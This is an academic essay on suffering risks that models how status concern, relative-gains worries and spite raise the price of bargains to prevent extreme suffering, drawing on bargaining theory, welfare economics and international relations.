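# Status, relative gains and hostility as objections to cheap bargains against extreme suffering

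## The argument that preventing extreme suffering is cheap

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a vastly larger scale than any so far. Writers on s-risks are mostly concerned with the very long-term future, and many think that preventing extreme suffering (suffering so intense that most moral views give strong reason to prevent it) should be among the first priorities for anyone trying to shape that future. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts the risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of a large project, such as running enormous numbers of digital minds to do a civilisation's computing. Agential s-risks involve someone causing suffering on purpose. Natural s-risks arise without anyone acting, as the suffering of wild animals does now.

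Several of these writers hope that people who care about suffering can prevent the worst of it by bargaining, without having to win a struggle for control of the future. According to this cheap-compromise argument, most other parties want wealth, knowledge, beauty or a long life, and extreme suffering is at most a by-product of getting those things, so they should be willing to give it up in return for modest concessions. The argument assumes that no party loses much merely because others are better off. Three familiar kinds of preference violate that assumption: concern for status, reluctance to let a rival gain more, and the wish that enemies suffer. No canonical text states this objection, but parts of it appear in work on s-risks, welfare economics, social psychology and international relations.

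### Two ideologies racing for the future

The bargaining parties are value systems, or the groups of people who hold them. Each controls some resources and wants the world to go a certain way, and the argument treats each much as an economist treats a buyer in a market. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two such parties. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end most suffering in the wild, even if that means losing most wildlife habitat. The two are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach.

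The two sides are evenly matched, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If total victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, the race is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 to each side. The pair (50, 50) is the disagreement point, which is what each side can expect if they don't reach an agreement. Neither side has reason to sign anything that gives it less than 50.

Now suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and supply lifelike robot animals and simulated wildlife that do not suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as total victory. Each side then gets about 60 for certain instead of an expected 50, so the deal is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves at least one party better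 off by its own standards and none worse off. These invented figures illustrate how a gain could arise but don't measure how large it would be in practice.

The gain comes from the shape of the trade-off. Put the welfarists' score *W* on one axis and the ecologists' score *E* on the other. Fighting gives the points on a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 0), one point for each probability of winning. The best available deals lie on a curve that bows out above that line, a concave frontier, for which Tomasik uses the illustrative formula

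*E* = 100 − *W*²/100.

On this curve, the ecologists lose only one point when the welfarists gain their first 10, because the first concessions are the ones the ecologists mind least. They lose 19 as *W* rises from 90 to 100. At *W* = 60 the ecologists still have 64, and both sides do better than in the race under any deal with *W* between 50 and about 70.

A weak party can gain too. If the welfarists had only a 20% chance of winning, the disagreement point would be (20, 80). Tomasik applies a standard rule from bargaining theory, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, and gets roughly (34, 88). He says plainly that compromise depends on power, and the ecologists get far more of what they want because they were more likely to win.

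Tomasik writes that all this holds when two sets of values are not "complete polar opposites". If one side scores every outcome at exactly 100 minus the other side's score, the two scores always add up to 100, and no deal can give both sides more than 50. But some of his other examples show that a deal may offer no gain even when the two sides' values are not opposites. A party that wants only paperclips has nothing against staples. Yet if it shares a fixed stock of metal with a party that wants only staples, and neither minds risk, a guaranteed split is worth no more to either than the equivalent gamble. A party with increasing returns may prefer to fight. Tomasik imagines someone who values a happy brain by the square of its size. To that person, half the available matter is worth a quarter of the maximum, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth half.

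Suffering looks easier to bargain over than metal. Someone who wants to reduce suffering isn't trying to fill the universe with anything, and so mostly doesn't compete with others for resources. Tomasik's example is a future in which many parties run learning programs that happen to suffer. Those who object could pay the others to switch to painless programs that cost slightly more to run, offering stars and planets that they would otherwise have had some chance of controlling. This is the same bargain as paying a factory to pollute less. The argument depends on the extra cost being small, and nobody can yet say what a painless substitute would cost. Some people will also not accept substitutes. Tomasik notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he was glad to have real predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with robots.

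### Trading across moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) applies the same idea to two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares above all about farm animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally, though he enjoys plenty of vegetarian food. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to the poor for as long as he gives up meat. Paul accepts a minor inconvenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for fighting poverty, while Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

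Moral trade, in the sense that matters here, is an exchange like this one, which leaves each party better off by the standard of its own moral view. (Ord's formal definition is a bit wider. He counts any trade that differences in moral views make possible, so it also takes in a vegetarian who pays strangers cash to stop eating meat.)

Opposition on one issue need not prevent a trade. Ord's second pair, Rebecca and Christopher, are about to give $1,000 each to rival campaigns over a gun control bill, and the two gifts would largely cancel out. Both think well of the charity Oxfam and would rather it received the $2,000, so they donate to it instead. Ord requires that the two views not be diametrically opposed on everything, which is close to Tomasik's requirement. Ord also stresses the default, meaning what happens without a trade. A party will refuse an option that leaves it worse off than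 the default, even if that option is efficient.

Proponents of these bargains hope that people with different values can agree on preventing extreme suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk by Max Daniel in Boston, states that "all plausible value systems agree that suffering, all else being equal, is undesirable." DiGiovanni makes the slightly weaker claim that most views hold that severe suffering should be prevented, but differ on what is positively valuable. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that because several value systems already favor avoiding the worst outcomes, people focused on suffering have a practical reason to seek compromises with their adherents.

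Daniel's sentence is easier to accept as moral philosophy than as a prediction of who will take part in the bargaining. A person who wants an enemy to suffer may well hold an implausible value system, but if bargains depend on power, that implausibility doesn't reduce the person's share. The person may also agree that suffering is bad in general and make an exception for the enemy.

Daniel argues in the talk that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the worry about s-risks, since vast suffering could come about by accident or through conflict between parties who all dislike suffering. That may be right about how s-risks begin, but it leaves open who would oppose ending them, because a party that played no part in causing some suffering can still object to its relief.

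Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, calls two views resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. Trade goes well in these cases. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Splitting the universe would give each half of what it wants, while a shared society of beings who are both blissful and wise might give each nearly everything. Two groups can also want different places. People with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way for their utopia and leave the other reachable galaxies to total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, and both would get close to their best possible future.

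The essay applies this reasoning to digital minds and gives almost the full cheap-compromise argument. Most people might care little about the welfare of such minds, but if improving it would require little sacrifice from them, the minority who do care could bargain for large improvements.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt, however, that a compromise would add much when each side's satisfaction keeps rising in proportion to the resources it controls and each has its own very specific best use for them. People with similar views can also have little to gain from trade. Two people who agree that worship matters most but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship serves both gods.

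### The premises

Put together, these sources support an argument with five premises.

1. At least one party with some bargaining power cares a great deal about preventing extreme suffering.
2. The other parties can get nearly all of what they want without extreme suffering, at a small extra cost.
3. No party counts it as a loss merely that others are better off, whether those others are the beings spared or the rivals who wanted them spared. *(This premise assumes independent preferences.)*
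4. The party that cares about suffering can offer the others something they value more than that small extra cost.
5. The parties can find such a deal, trust one another to keep it, and refrain from extortion.

If all five hold, some agreement prevents most extreme suffering and gives every party more than it would get without a deal, and the parties can be expected to reach it.

Forethought has discussed premise 5. It expects that superintelligent advisers could write unbreakable contracts and make searching for deals nearly effortless, and its main worry is threats. For example, if Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Premise 4 also has a known weakness. Tomasik notes that people sometimes become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money to give up a value they hold sacred, though they may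 accept another sacred value in exchange.

Premise 3 gets less notice because the usual examples already satisfy it. Preferences are interdependent when they depend on how other parties fare, for better or worse, and independent otherwise. "Other parties" must include the beings who would suffer, who usually have no part in the bargaining. Paul is neutral about animals, so the only drawback to him of sparing a chicken is the inconvenience of his new diet. The majority in the digital-minds example cares little about those minds, so it gives their welfare zero or slightly positive weight. If the majority gave it negative weight, the minority would have to compensate them for both the cost of the better software and the annoyance of seeing those minds do well.

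Strictly, the independence premise only has to rule out preferences for others to do worse. Compassion also makes a party's preferences depend on how others fare, but it makes the bargain easier, because a party that is glad when others do well will accept less in return for relieving their suffering.

Bargaining theory does not need premise 3. Ord plots each option by how good it is on one view and how good it is on the other, and notes that opposed views merely give the plot a negative slope. The same plot can include a party that hates its rival. Its hatred lowers its score for every option that helps the rival, so some options that would have beaten the default no longer do. Premise 3 supports the claim that preventing extreme suffering requires giving up little. Without it, more must be given up, and how much more depends on how strong the hostility is.

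### Three preferences that break the third premise

A positional preference is a preference for standing high relative to others in rank, income or esteem. For example, an employee might be proud of having the only corner office on the floor. If the firm moves to a building where everybody gets one, he loses a distinction he cared about, even though his desk, view and salary stay the same.

A relative-gains concern is a reluctance to accept a gain because a rival would gain more. Two cafés face each other across a street, and the local council offers to close the road to cars on Saturdays. One owner expects to get ten extra customers each Saturday and expects the café opposite, which has a larger terrace, to get forty. She opposes the closure, even though this means giving up the ten customers. She may fear that her competitor will use the extra money to undercut her, or she may just hate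 falling behind.

A hostile preference is a wish, held for its own sake, that some others fare badly. It is known as spite in the literature on conflict between AI systems. For example, a driver who has been cut up on the motorway may be pleased to see the offending car stranded with a flat tyre a few miles later, and a little sorry if someone stops to help. The wish can also have a moral justification, as it does for survey respondents who say that wrongdoers deserve to suffer forever. DiGiovanni lists retributive agents alongside malevolent ones as possible causes of agential s-risks.

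Much deliberate cruelty involves none of the three. The talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man called Matt has the job of persuading copies of human minds to run their owners' homes. When one copy, Greta, refuses, Matt speeds up time for her so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds, and she gives in. Matt wanted obedience, so he would have no reason to refuse household software that obeyed and felt nothing. Similarly, a factory farmer would lose nothing by raising animals that felt no pain if they produced the same meat at the same cost. Whether a bargain would work in these cases depends on premise 2 and the price of a substitute. The same is true of Alice's threat against the animals, because she cares whether they suffer only because Bob will pay to stop it.

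A rough test is to ask whether the party would still mind the victims' relief if it already had everything else it wanted. Matt would not mind, but the angry driver would, and no painless substitute can satisfy him because he wants the other man to have a bad afternoon. Two parties who each wanted only the other's failure would be the polar opposites that Tomasik excludes, even if they had similar tastes in wildlife or art.

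### Why "separable" is the wrong word

The idea behind premise 3 seems to be that each party's concerns can be kept apart from everyone else's. This is stronger than separability in the economic sense relevant here, which requires only that the way a party ranks its own options does not change with what others have. A party with separable preferences can still care a great deal about what happens to others.

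Take a woman who values her own income dollar for dollar and subtracts ten cents for every dollar her neighbour earns. Write her income as *x* and the neighbour's as *y*, and her satisfaction is

*U*(*x*, *y*) = *x* − 0.1*y*.

She prefers a job at $50,000 to one at $40,000 however much her neighbour earns. Her preferences are separable because her ranking of her own options doesn't depend on the neighbour's income. They aren't independent, though, because independence would require *U* to stay the same whatever happens to *y*. If the neighbour gets a $10,000 raise, she is as much worse off as if her own pay had dropped by $1,000, even though her own options haven't changed. Preferences can therefore be separable without being independent, although independent preferences are always separable.

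Concern for status can violate both separability and independence. A man who wants a bigger car only because his neighbours have bought bigger cars ranks his own options differently depending on what others own, and an observer could infer this from his purchases. A hostile party, by contrast, might choose its own food, housing and investments exactly as an indifferent party would, and reveal its hostility only when someone proposes to relieve the people it hates. The cheap-compromise argument therefore needs independence, or at least the part of it that rules out objecting to others' gains. Evidence that people make their own choices without regard to what others have would establish only separability.

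## Bargaining theory when parties care how others fare

A party that minds other people's relief will want more for agreeing to it, and a small model is enough to work out how much more. Party A controls something that causes suffering, and party B wants it to stop. Write m_A and m_B for their material payoffs, meaning how well each does before it takes any notice of the other, in units of some resource that they can hand over to one another. Their overall satisfaction is

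u_A = m_A − αm_B and u_B = m_B − βm_A.

The hostility weights α and β are the most each party would give up of its own benefit to stop the other from gaining one unit. At α = 0.5, A would sacrifice up to 50 units to stop B from gaining 100. A weight of zero means indifference, and a negative weight would mean goodwill. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, uses the same linear form to compare groups whose members wish one another well or ill. The bargain below and its numbers are invented for illustration.

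### The price of relief

Suppose the relief is worth *r* = 100 to B and costs A *c* = 1, and B offers A a payment *t*. If they make the deal, m_A changes by *t* − *c* and m_B by *r* − *t*. A accepts if

(*t* − *c*) − α(*r* − *t*) ≥ 0, which means *t* ≥ (*c* + α*r*)/(1 + α).

B accepts if

(*r* − *t*) − β(*t* − *c*) ≥ 0, which means *t* ≤ (*r* + β*c*)/(1 + β).

If B bears A no ill will (β = 0), B will pay anything up to 100. An indifferent A (α = 0) will accept as little as 1. Even mild dislike (α = 0.1) raises A's lowest price to 10, and it rises to 34 at α = 0.5 and 50.5 at α = 1.

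It helps to think in terms of shares. The deal creates a net gain of *r* − *c* = 99. On top of its costs, A insists on a fraction α/(1 + α) of that gain, which is a third at α = 0.5 and half at α = 1. B insists on β/(1 + β). A deal exists when these two fractions add up to no more than one, and multiplying out gives the condition

(*r* − *c*)(1 − αβ) ≥ 0.

If relief is worth more than it costs and αβ is at most 1, some price suits both parties. When B doesn't care how A fares, such a price exists however much A hates B, although at α = 10 A demands at least 91 of the 100 that relief is worth to B.

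The cheap-compromise argument weakens well before agreement becomes impossible. It relies on *c* being small, but once A is hostile, *c* has little effect on the price. If engineers find a painless substitute that costs 0.01 instead of 1, an indifferent A's price falls by a factor of a hundred, while the price for an A with α = 0.5 only falls from 34 to 33.34. A hostile A's price depends mainly on *r*, the amount of good that the relief does. If *r* is a million and *c* is still 1, an indifferent A still accepts 1, but an A with α = 0.1 wants about 91,000. The relief at stake in an s-risk is enormous, so a hostility weight that would add little to the price in an ordinary dispute adds a great deal here. B's willingness to pay grows in step with *r*, so a deal still exists, but it requires more than a modest concession.

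These figures are the least A would accept, and A may hold out for more even if it feels nothing about B. Tomasik borrowed a rule from bargaining theory that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Here it puts the payment halfway between A's lowest price and B's highest, which is 50.5 when A is indifferent and 75.25 when α = 1. Hostility raises A's lowest price fiftyfold but raises the price under this rule by only about half. How much hostility harms a bargain depends on how hard A would have bargained if indifferent.

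### When someone else has to pay

If A is hostile to B, it values B's payment both for making A richer and for making B poorer. But those who suffer often have nothing to pay with. Farm animals own no property, and digital minds may not either. If a third party pays instead, and A doesn't care how that party fares, A no longer gets the satisfaction of seeing B pay. A then accepts the bargain if *t* − *c* − α*r* ≥ 0, so its lowest price is *c* + α*r*.

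| A's hostility weight α | Lowest price if B pays | Lowest price if a neutral third party pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 51 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 101 |
| 2 | 67 | 201 |

At α = 1, the third party would have to pay A 101 for relief worth 100 to the victims, although A would sell the same relief to B for 50.5. Even a benefactor who valued the relief as much as the victims did would refuse. Most benefactors probably value it less. One who values it at 30 can make a deal with A only if α is 0.29 or below. One who values it at 100 but has only 20 units to spend cannot make a deal if α is 0.5.

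A may also be indifferent to the victims but hostile to the people campaigning for them. If the campaigner values the relief at 100, the prices in the middle column apply, with the campaigner in B's place. A political faction might have no view about insects and still demand a high price for protecting them, because protecting them would be a win for its opponents.

Several benefactors could pool their money, but each may wait for the others. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, give an example with three people. Two of them have one unit each, and both count a gain to the third, who has nothing, as two-thirds as good as a gain to themselves. Neither gives alone, because she would lose 1 unit and gain the equivalent of two-thirds. If both gave, the third person would have 2 units, which each giver would value at 4/3, more than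 the 1 she gave up. Benefactors in this position need a binding agreement with each other before anyone can make one with A.

### When both sides prefer harm

If αβ is greater than 1, the shares that A and B insist on add up to more than the whole gain, and both may welcome a loss. Let α = β = 2, and suppose each loses 10 in a storm. A's own loss makes it 10 worse off, but B's loss makes it 20 better off, so A ends up 10 better off overall. The same is true of B, so both would agree to cause the storm if they could.

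Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a "hateful society", an economy of two identical people who each subtract twice the other's wellbeing from their own. If they throw away all their goods and consume nothing, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because any change that made one of them better off would make the other worse off.

*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) reaches the same threshold with a different model, in which each person cares about the other's overall satisfaction, including whatever the other feels about her. Suppose two people each put a weight of −0.5 on the other's satisfaction and the first one gains a unit. Her neighbour's satisfaction falls by half a unit, which raises hers by a quarter, which lowers the neighbour's by another eighth, and so on. The first person's satisfaction settles at 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3. These effects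 shrink towards zero only if the product of the two weights is below 1, a condition Heifetz and colleagues describe as "non-explosive mutual affection". When it holds, solving their equations gives each person the same ranking of material outcomes as in the simpler model.

Concern for relative gains cannot, by itself, push the product αβ above the threshold of 1. If A cares equally about its own payoff and its lead over B, its satisfaction is m_A + (m_A − m_B), or 2m_A − m_B, which ranks outcomes exactly as α = 0.5 does. As the lead matters more to A, α rises towards 1, but it reaches 1 only when A cares about nothing else. For αβ to exceed 1, at least one party must have a weight above 1, a hostile preference under which it would give up more than one unit of its own payoff to stop the other from gaining one.

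The linear model also assumes that A dislikes B's gains equally whether B is ahead or behind, so it may understate the prospects of relief for the worst off. Dufwenberg and colleagues discuss an alternative proposed by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike gains to those ahead of them and welcome gains to those behind them. Such a person might help beings far worse off than himself without any payment, but could still resent a bargain that made a richer rival richer. If concern for status works like this, it mainly obstructs deals between competitors, and it harms the victims only when their relief depends on such a deal.

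### Settling instead of fighting

So far, the failure of a deal has left things as they were, but it may instead lead to a fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which became central to the study of international conflict, examines why states ever fight, given that fighting is costly to both. In its example, two people can divide $100 peacefully, or they can each pay $20 to fight for the whole amount with even odds. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so they should both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, *p* be A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of war. Both sides then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − c_A and *p* + c_B.

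Fearon makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, "as a consumption good". A hostile state need not enjoy fighting, but it counts the damage to its enemy as a point in favour of war. A will accept a share *x* of the prize if

*x* − α(1 − *x*) ≥ (*p* − c_A) − α(1 − *p* − c_B).

B's condition has the same form. The peaceful splits now run from *p* − (c_A − αc_B)/(1 + α) to *p* + (c_B − βc_A)/(1 + β), and the width of this range is

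(c_A + c_B)(1 − αβ)/((1 + α)(1 + β)).

If war costs each side 0.1, the bargaining range is 0.2 wide when neither party cares how the other fares. It shrinks to 0.067 when α = β = 0.5 and to zero when α = β = 1. In Fearon's example, A could get $30 to $70 in the first case, about $43 to $57 in the second, and exactly $50 in the third, which neither side would prefer to a fight.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe both effects in this formula when they discuss conflict between AI systems. A spiteful party minds a destructive conflict less, because the conflict also destroys what its opponent has, and it gains more from winning, because the opponent ends up with less. In the expression for A's lowest acceptable share, c_A − αc_B is the reduced loss from fighting, and dividing by 1 + α reflects the larger gain from winning. The reduced loss can be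 negative. If A's loss from fighting would be 0.05 and B's 0.2, an A with α = 0.5 prefers war to a peaceful share equal to its chance of winning, and B has to offer it about 0.03 more. If B is indifferent to A, it would still prefer making that offer to fighting, since it would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid the war.

Moderate hostility, then, does not explain war in Fearon's sense, because some peaceful split remains that both sides prefer to war. But it narrows the range of such splits, so the problems that he thinks do explain war can more easily cause one. One of these is private information, which each side has reason to misrepresent. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 60%, while B puts A's chance at 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points. With costs of 0.1 each, parties indifferent to how the other fares can disagree by up to 20 points and still find a split they both prefer to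 war. At α = β = 0.5, they can disagree by less than 7 points, so this gap would be enough to start a war.

Another of Fearon's explanations is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. He also allows that some prizes might be impossible to divide, but finds this less convincing because states can usually add side payments or take turns. Powell (2006) disputes that indivisible prizes eliminate the bargaining range.

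### Finding the deal

The incentive to misrepresent also affects the sale of relief. An indifferent A would like B to believe that α = 1, because B would then expect to pay at least 50.5 for relief that A would sell for 1. If B suspects a bluff and refuses to pay more than 20, it may be right. But if A's hatred is real, nobody gets any relief, even though B would have gained from paying 60. The possibility of hostility can therefore do harm even when A is indifferent, as long as real hostility is common enough to make the claim plausible.

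All the deals so far have also assumed an enforceable contract. Benjamin (2010), in *Social Preferences and the Efficiency of Bilateral Exchange*, studies exchange without one. One person first makes a sacrifice that helps the other, who then decides how much to do in return. For example, an employer might pay a generous wage and hope for extra effort. If the worker follows a rule of fairness that gives both of them more when there is more to share, a selfish or altruistic employer will want to make the total as large as she can. An employer who would accept a lower payoff to come out ahead of the worker may not. The exchange can then stop short of an outcome that would have been better for both.

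Concern for how others fare can also prevent trade in markets. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018) gives examples of exchange economies with four traders in which no equilibrium with trade exists, even though all four would gain a good deal from trading if each cared only about their own consumption. In one example, only one trader is spiteful, and only towards a competitor on the same side of the market.

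Spite does not always make people materially poorer. Milchtaich shows that two players in a symmetric game can end up with higher payoffs if they resent each other than if they are selfish, and with lower payoffs if they mildly care about each other. These reversals can occur only at unstable equilibria. At stable ones, a little more goodwill either raises the total payoff or leaves it unchanged. The reversals do not occur in the bargaining model, because the parties choose a deal together and do not have to guess each other's moves.

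### More than two parties

Bargaining may be easier in a future with many value systems. The presence of other groups does not weaken a party's hatred of one particular group, but it might weaken concern for relative position, since when a party has ten rivals, a gain by one of them only slightly lowers its position relative to the whole group.

To represent this, let each of *n* parties subtract *k* times the average payoff of the others from its own. Its weight on any single rival is then *k*/(*n* − 1). Dufwenberg and colleagues trace this form to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who considered only the benevolent case. With *k* = 1 and two parties, A's lowest price for relief is 50.5, as before, and B's highest price is also 50.5, so neither gains. With eleven parties, A's weight on B is only 0.1. A's lowest price falls to 10 and B's highest price rises to 91, which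 leaves a wide range of prices that both would accept.

But the other nine parties each lose 9.9 units of satisfaction because the deal makes A and B materially better off by 99 units between them. Together the nine lose 89.1, exactly as much satisfaction as A and B gain. Everyone's satisfaction adds up to (1 − *k*) times the total material payoff, so at *k* = 1 the sum is always zero and any deal that pleases somebody must displease somebody else.

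A and B could try to buy the bystanders' consent. At *k* = 1, each of the eleven parties needs 9 units to feel no worse off, which uses up all 99. At *k* = 0.5, each needs about 4.7, or 52 in total, and the remaining 47 can make them all better off. Whether relief is cheap therefore depends a good deal on who has a veto. Two parties free to make their own arrangements may find a bargain easy, while a settlement that needs everyone's consent has to compensate parties that have nothing to do with the suffering.

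### The dispute over relative gains

Scholars of international relations argued over much the same problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco, drawing partly on a case study of trade negotiations, held that states often turn down cooperation that would benefit them because a partner would gain more. Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this concern matters a great deal between two states and much less among many. He added that between two states it matters most when their absolute gains already tempt each to cheat the other.

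The drop from 50.5 to 10 in the model illustrates Snidal's point about numbers. When a state has many rivals of similar size, it is usually a mistake to refuse a profitable deal with one of them because its partner would gain more, since the deal also puts both partners ahead of everyone else. The excluded states then have a reason to seek their own deals. If they all find equally good ones, every state ends up richer, but at *k* = 1 none is more satisfied than before.

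Snidal allowed that relative gains could still shape cooperation when a few states dominate. That qualification is important for a bargain over the long-term future. In Tomasik's example, only two ideologies were racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. Grieco's worry about rivals is strongest in such a case, and a hundred smaller groups would not have helped much if the two leaders compared themselves only with each other.

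Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned whether states have a preference for relative gains and traced their concern with such gains to the constraints they face. A state that wants only its own prosperity may have to care about its neighbour's gains if the neighbour could turn them into weapons. Suppose B could later use 30% of whatever it gained to take resources from A. A would treat B's gains as though α were 0.3, even though it did not mind B doing well. That concern would vanish if the attack became impossible.

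If A is only afraid of B, inspections, guarantees or strong defences could reduce what A demands in return for relief to its earlier level, but they would do nothing if A wants B to fare badly. Fear is also a poor reason to oppose relief for most victims, since farm animals will not use their improved health to attack anyone. It is a better reason to be wary of paying or empowering the people who speak for them.

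### What markets can hide

People trade with strangers all the time and don't seem to mind that the strangers benefit, but this is weak evidence that strong hostility is rare. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) proves that, under standard assumptions, a person's demand for goods is independent of what others have exactly when her preferences are separable. If everybody's preferences are separable, the market reaches the same equilibria as it would if they all cared only about their own consumption, so an economist who saw only prices and purchases could not tell an envious population from an indifferent one. One buyer in a large market can do little about other people's welfare by changing her shopping, so her ill will shows only when someone proposes to help the people she resents.

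Dufwenberg and colleagues also ask when spite leads to waste. Their condition, which they call social monotonicity, is that any extra resources could be distributed so that everyone ended up better off. In the linear models above, this means that αβ is below 1 for two parties and *k* is below 1 for many. If the condition holds, every Pareto efficient outcome is also efficient in the narrow sense that ignores people's feelings about one another, so destroying goods out of spite is never efficient. The Second Welfare Theorem then also holds, which means that a society can reach any efficient outcome through markets if it first makes suitable transfers of wealth.

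The First Welfare Theorem, which states that competitive markets reach an efficient outcome, generally fails when parties care how others fare. For example, the two would-be donors each wait for the other to give because their kindness is uncoordinated. The theory is still fairly encouraging for someone trying to prevent extreme suffering, because as long as hostility stays below the threshold, enough extra wealth, properly distributed, could leave even the hostile parties better off after the relief. But markets will not arrange that distribution by themselves, and the theorems do not show that anyone would be willing to pay for it.

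Social monotonicity only requires that some acceptable distribution exists. Stark and Kosiorowski (2020), in *An Adverse Social Welfare Effect of Quadruply Gainful Trade*, show how a particular deal can make everyone richer and still do harm. They imagine two countries with two inhabitants each. Trade raises incomes from 2 and 4 to 6 and 7 in the poorer country, and from 8 and 12 to 10 and 13 in the richer one. The gaps shrink both within each country and between the two. But trade also brings the countries into contact, so people who used to compare themselves with one compatriot now compare themselves with three other people.

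Stark and Kosiorowski measure a person's relative deprivation by adding up how far other people's incomes exceed his own and dividing by the size of the group, himself included. Before trade the four people's deprivation comes to 3, and afterwards it comes to 6, while their total income rises from 26 to 36. If deprivation has a weight of *w* in each person's welfare and income has a weight of 1 − *w*, the change in total welfare is

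10(1 − *w*) − 3*w* = 10 − 13*w*,

which is negative if *w* is more than 10/13, or about 0.77.

That is a very heavy weight, since a unit of deprivation would have to matter more than three times as much as a unit of income. An individual may object at a lower weight. Before trade, the person whose income rises from 4 to 7 was the richest in his country and had nobody to envy. After trade his deprivation is 2.25, and he is worse off if *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that weight, an agreement that needed his consent would fail without extra compensation, even where trade increases total welfare.

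A settlement between value systems could itself change who compares themselves with whom. Communities that had ignored each other might start comparing themselves after negotiating over the same resources, and an estimate of their envy from before the negotiation would then be too low. The two-party model leaves out this effect because its hostility weights stay fixed whatever deal the parties make.

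### Additive values and hostile ones

In related work, Treutlein (2023), *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, analyses the proposal that agents with different values in distant parts of a very large universe could cooperate without any contact. If many of them reason alike, one agent's decision to promote other agents' values is evidence that others are making the same decision. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem and, in many of his results, assumes that utilities are additively separable. This means that each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's actions, so the value of an action in one place does not depend on what happens elsewhere.

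Additivity is a third condition, different from both independence and the separability that Dufwenberg and colleagues study. Treutlein points out that it excludes people who care about average happiness across the whole universe, and people for whom a good matters less the more of it exists elsewhere. Hateful values can still be additive, because someone who wants a certain group to suffer wherever its members live can add up their suffering place by place.

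Hostility conflicts with a different assumption, that some outcome makes every player better off than no cooperation would. In the two-party model, this amounts to requiring that αβ be below 1. Treutlein argues that the assumption loses little generality, since players who cannot gain have no reason to take part. That seems fair as a description of who joins a compromise, but the cheap-compromise argument needs more, because a party that stays out still controls its share of the resources and can keep using it to cause suffering.

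Treutlein also finds that cooperation between two players can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, much like the nine bystanders. He proves that with additive utilities there is always a compromise that no subgroup would want to abandon, provided each subgroup expects the worst response the outsiders could make while still pursuing an efficient outcome for themselves. If the outsiders would instead go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no such compromise.

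## What a settlement can do with a party that wants others to suffer

When a party hates too much to join a compromise, the others could give its hatred no weight, offer it something in return for stopping, or join forces to restrain it. They could also look for something short of real suffering that it would accept.

### Refusing to count the hatred

The economist John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism takes people's own preferences as the measure of what is good for them, so it needs a rule about hostile preferences. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, first replaces each person's actual preferences with those he would have if he knew all the facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state to choose. That removes hatred based on a mistake, such as a man's wish to see his neighbour ruined for a theft that someone else committed. Some hatred would survive,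 so Harsanyi also excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", however well informed they are. He argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another. The sadist remains a member of the moral community and his other interests still count, but his sadistic preferences do not.

Harsanyi concedes in a note that no one had yet worked out a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. This matters because people often justify their hatred. A woman who wants her daughter's murderer to suffer would say that she wants justice, and Harsanyi's list doesn't settle whether her wish is a form of resentment.

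The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a distinction that looks easier to apply, between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he argued that external preferences should be ignored, because including them means counting some people twice. Suppose two people want the same flat and their claims balance. If five neighbours want the second applicant to stay homeless, counting their wishes gives the first applicant six votes for a flat that only he will live in. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference* mentions critics who doubted that the two kinds can be clearly separated. For example, an employee's wish for the only corner office on the floor is about both what he gets and what his colleagues don't get.

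Dworkin's distinction creates a bigger problem for anyone trying to prevent suffering, because compassion is an external preference too. The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts this symmetry and argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for others' welfare, kind or malicious, where it makes a person's preferences diverge from that person's own welfare. This does no harm if the evaluator counts the victims' welfare directly, but in a bargain there may be nobody who does. Farm animals and digital minds depend on other people's concern for them, and a rule that excluded all external preferences would exclude that concern too.

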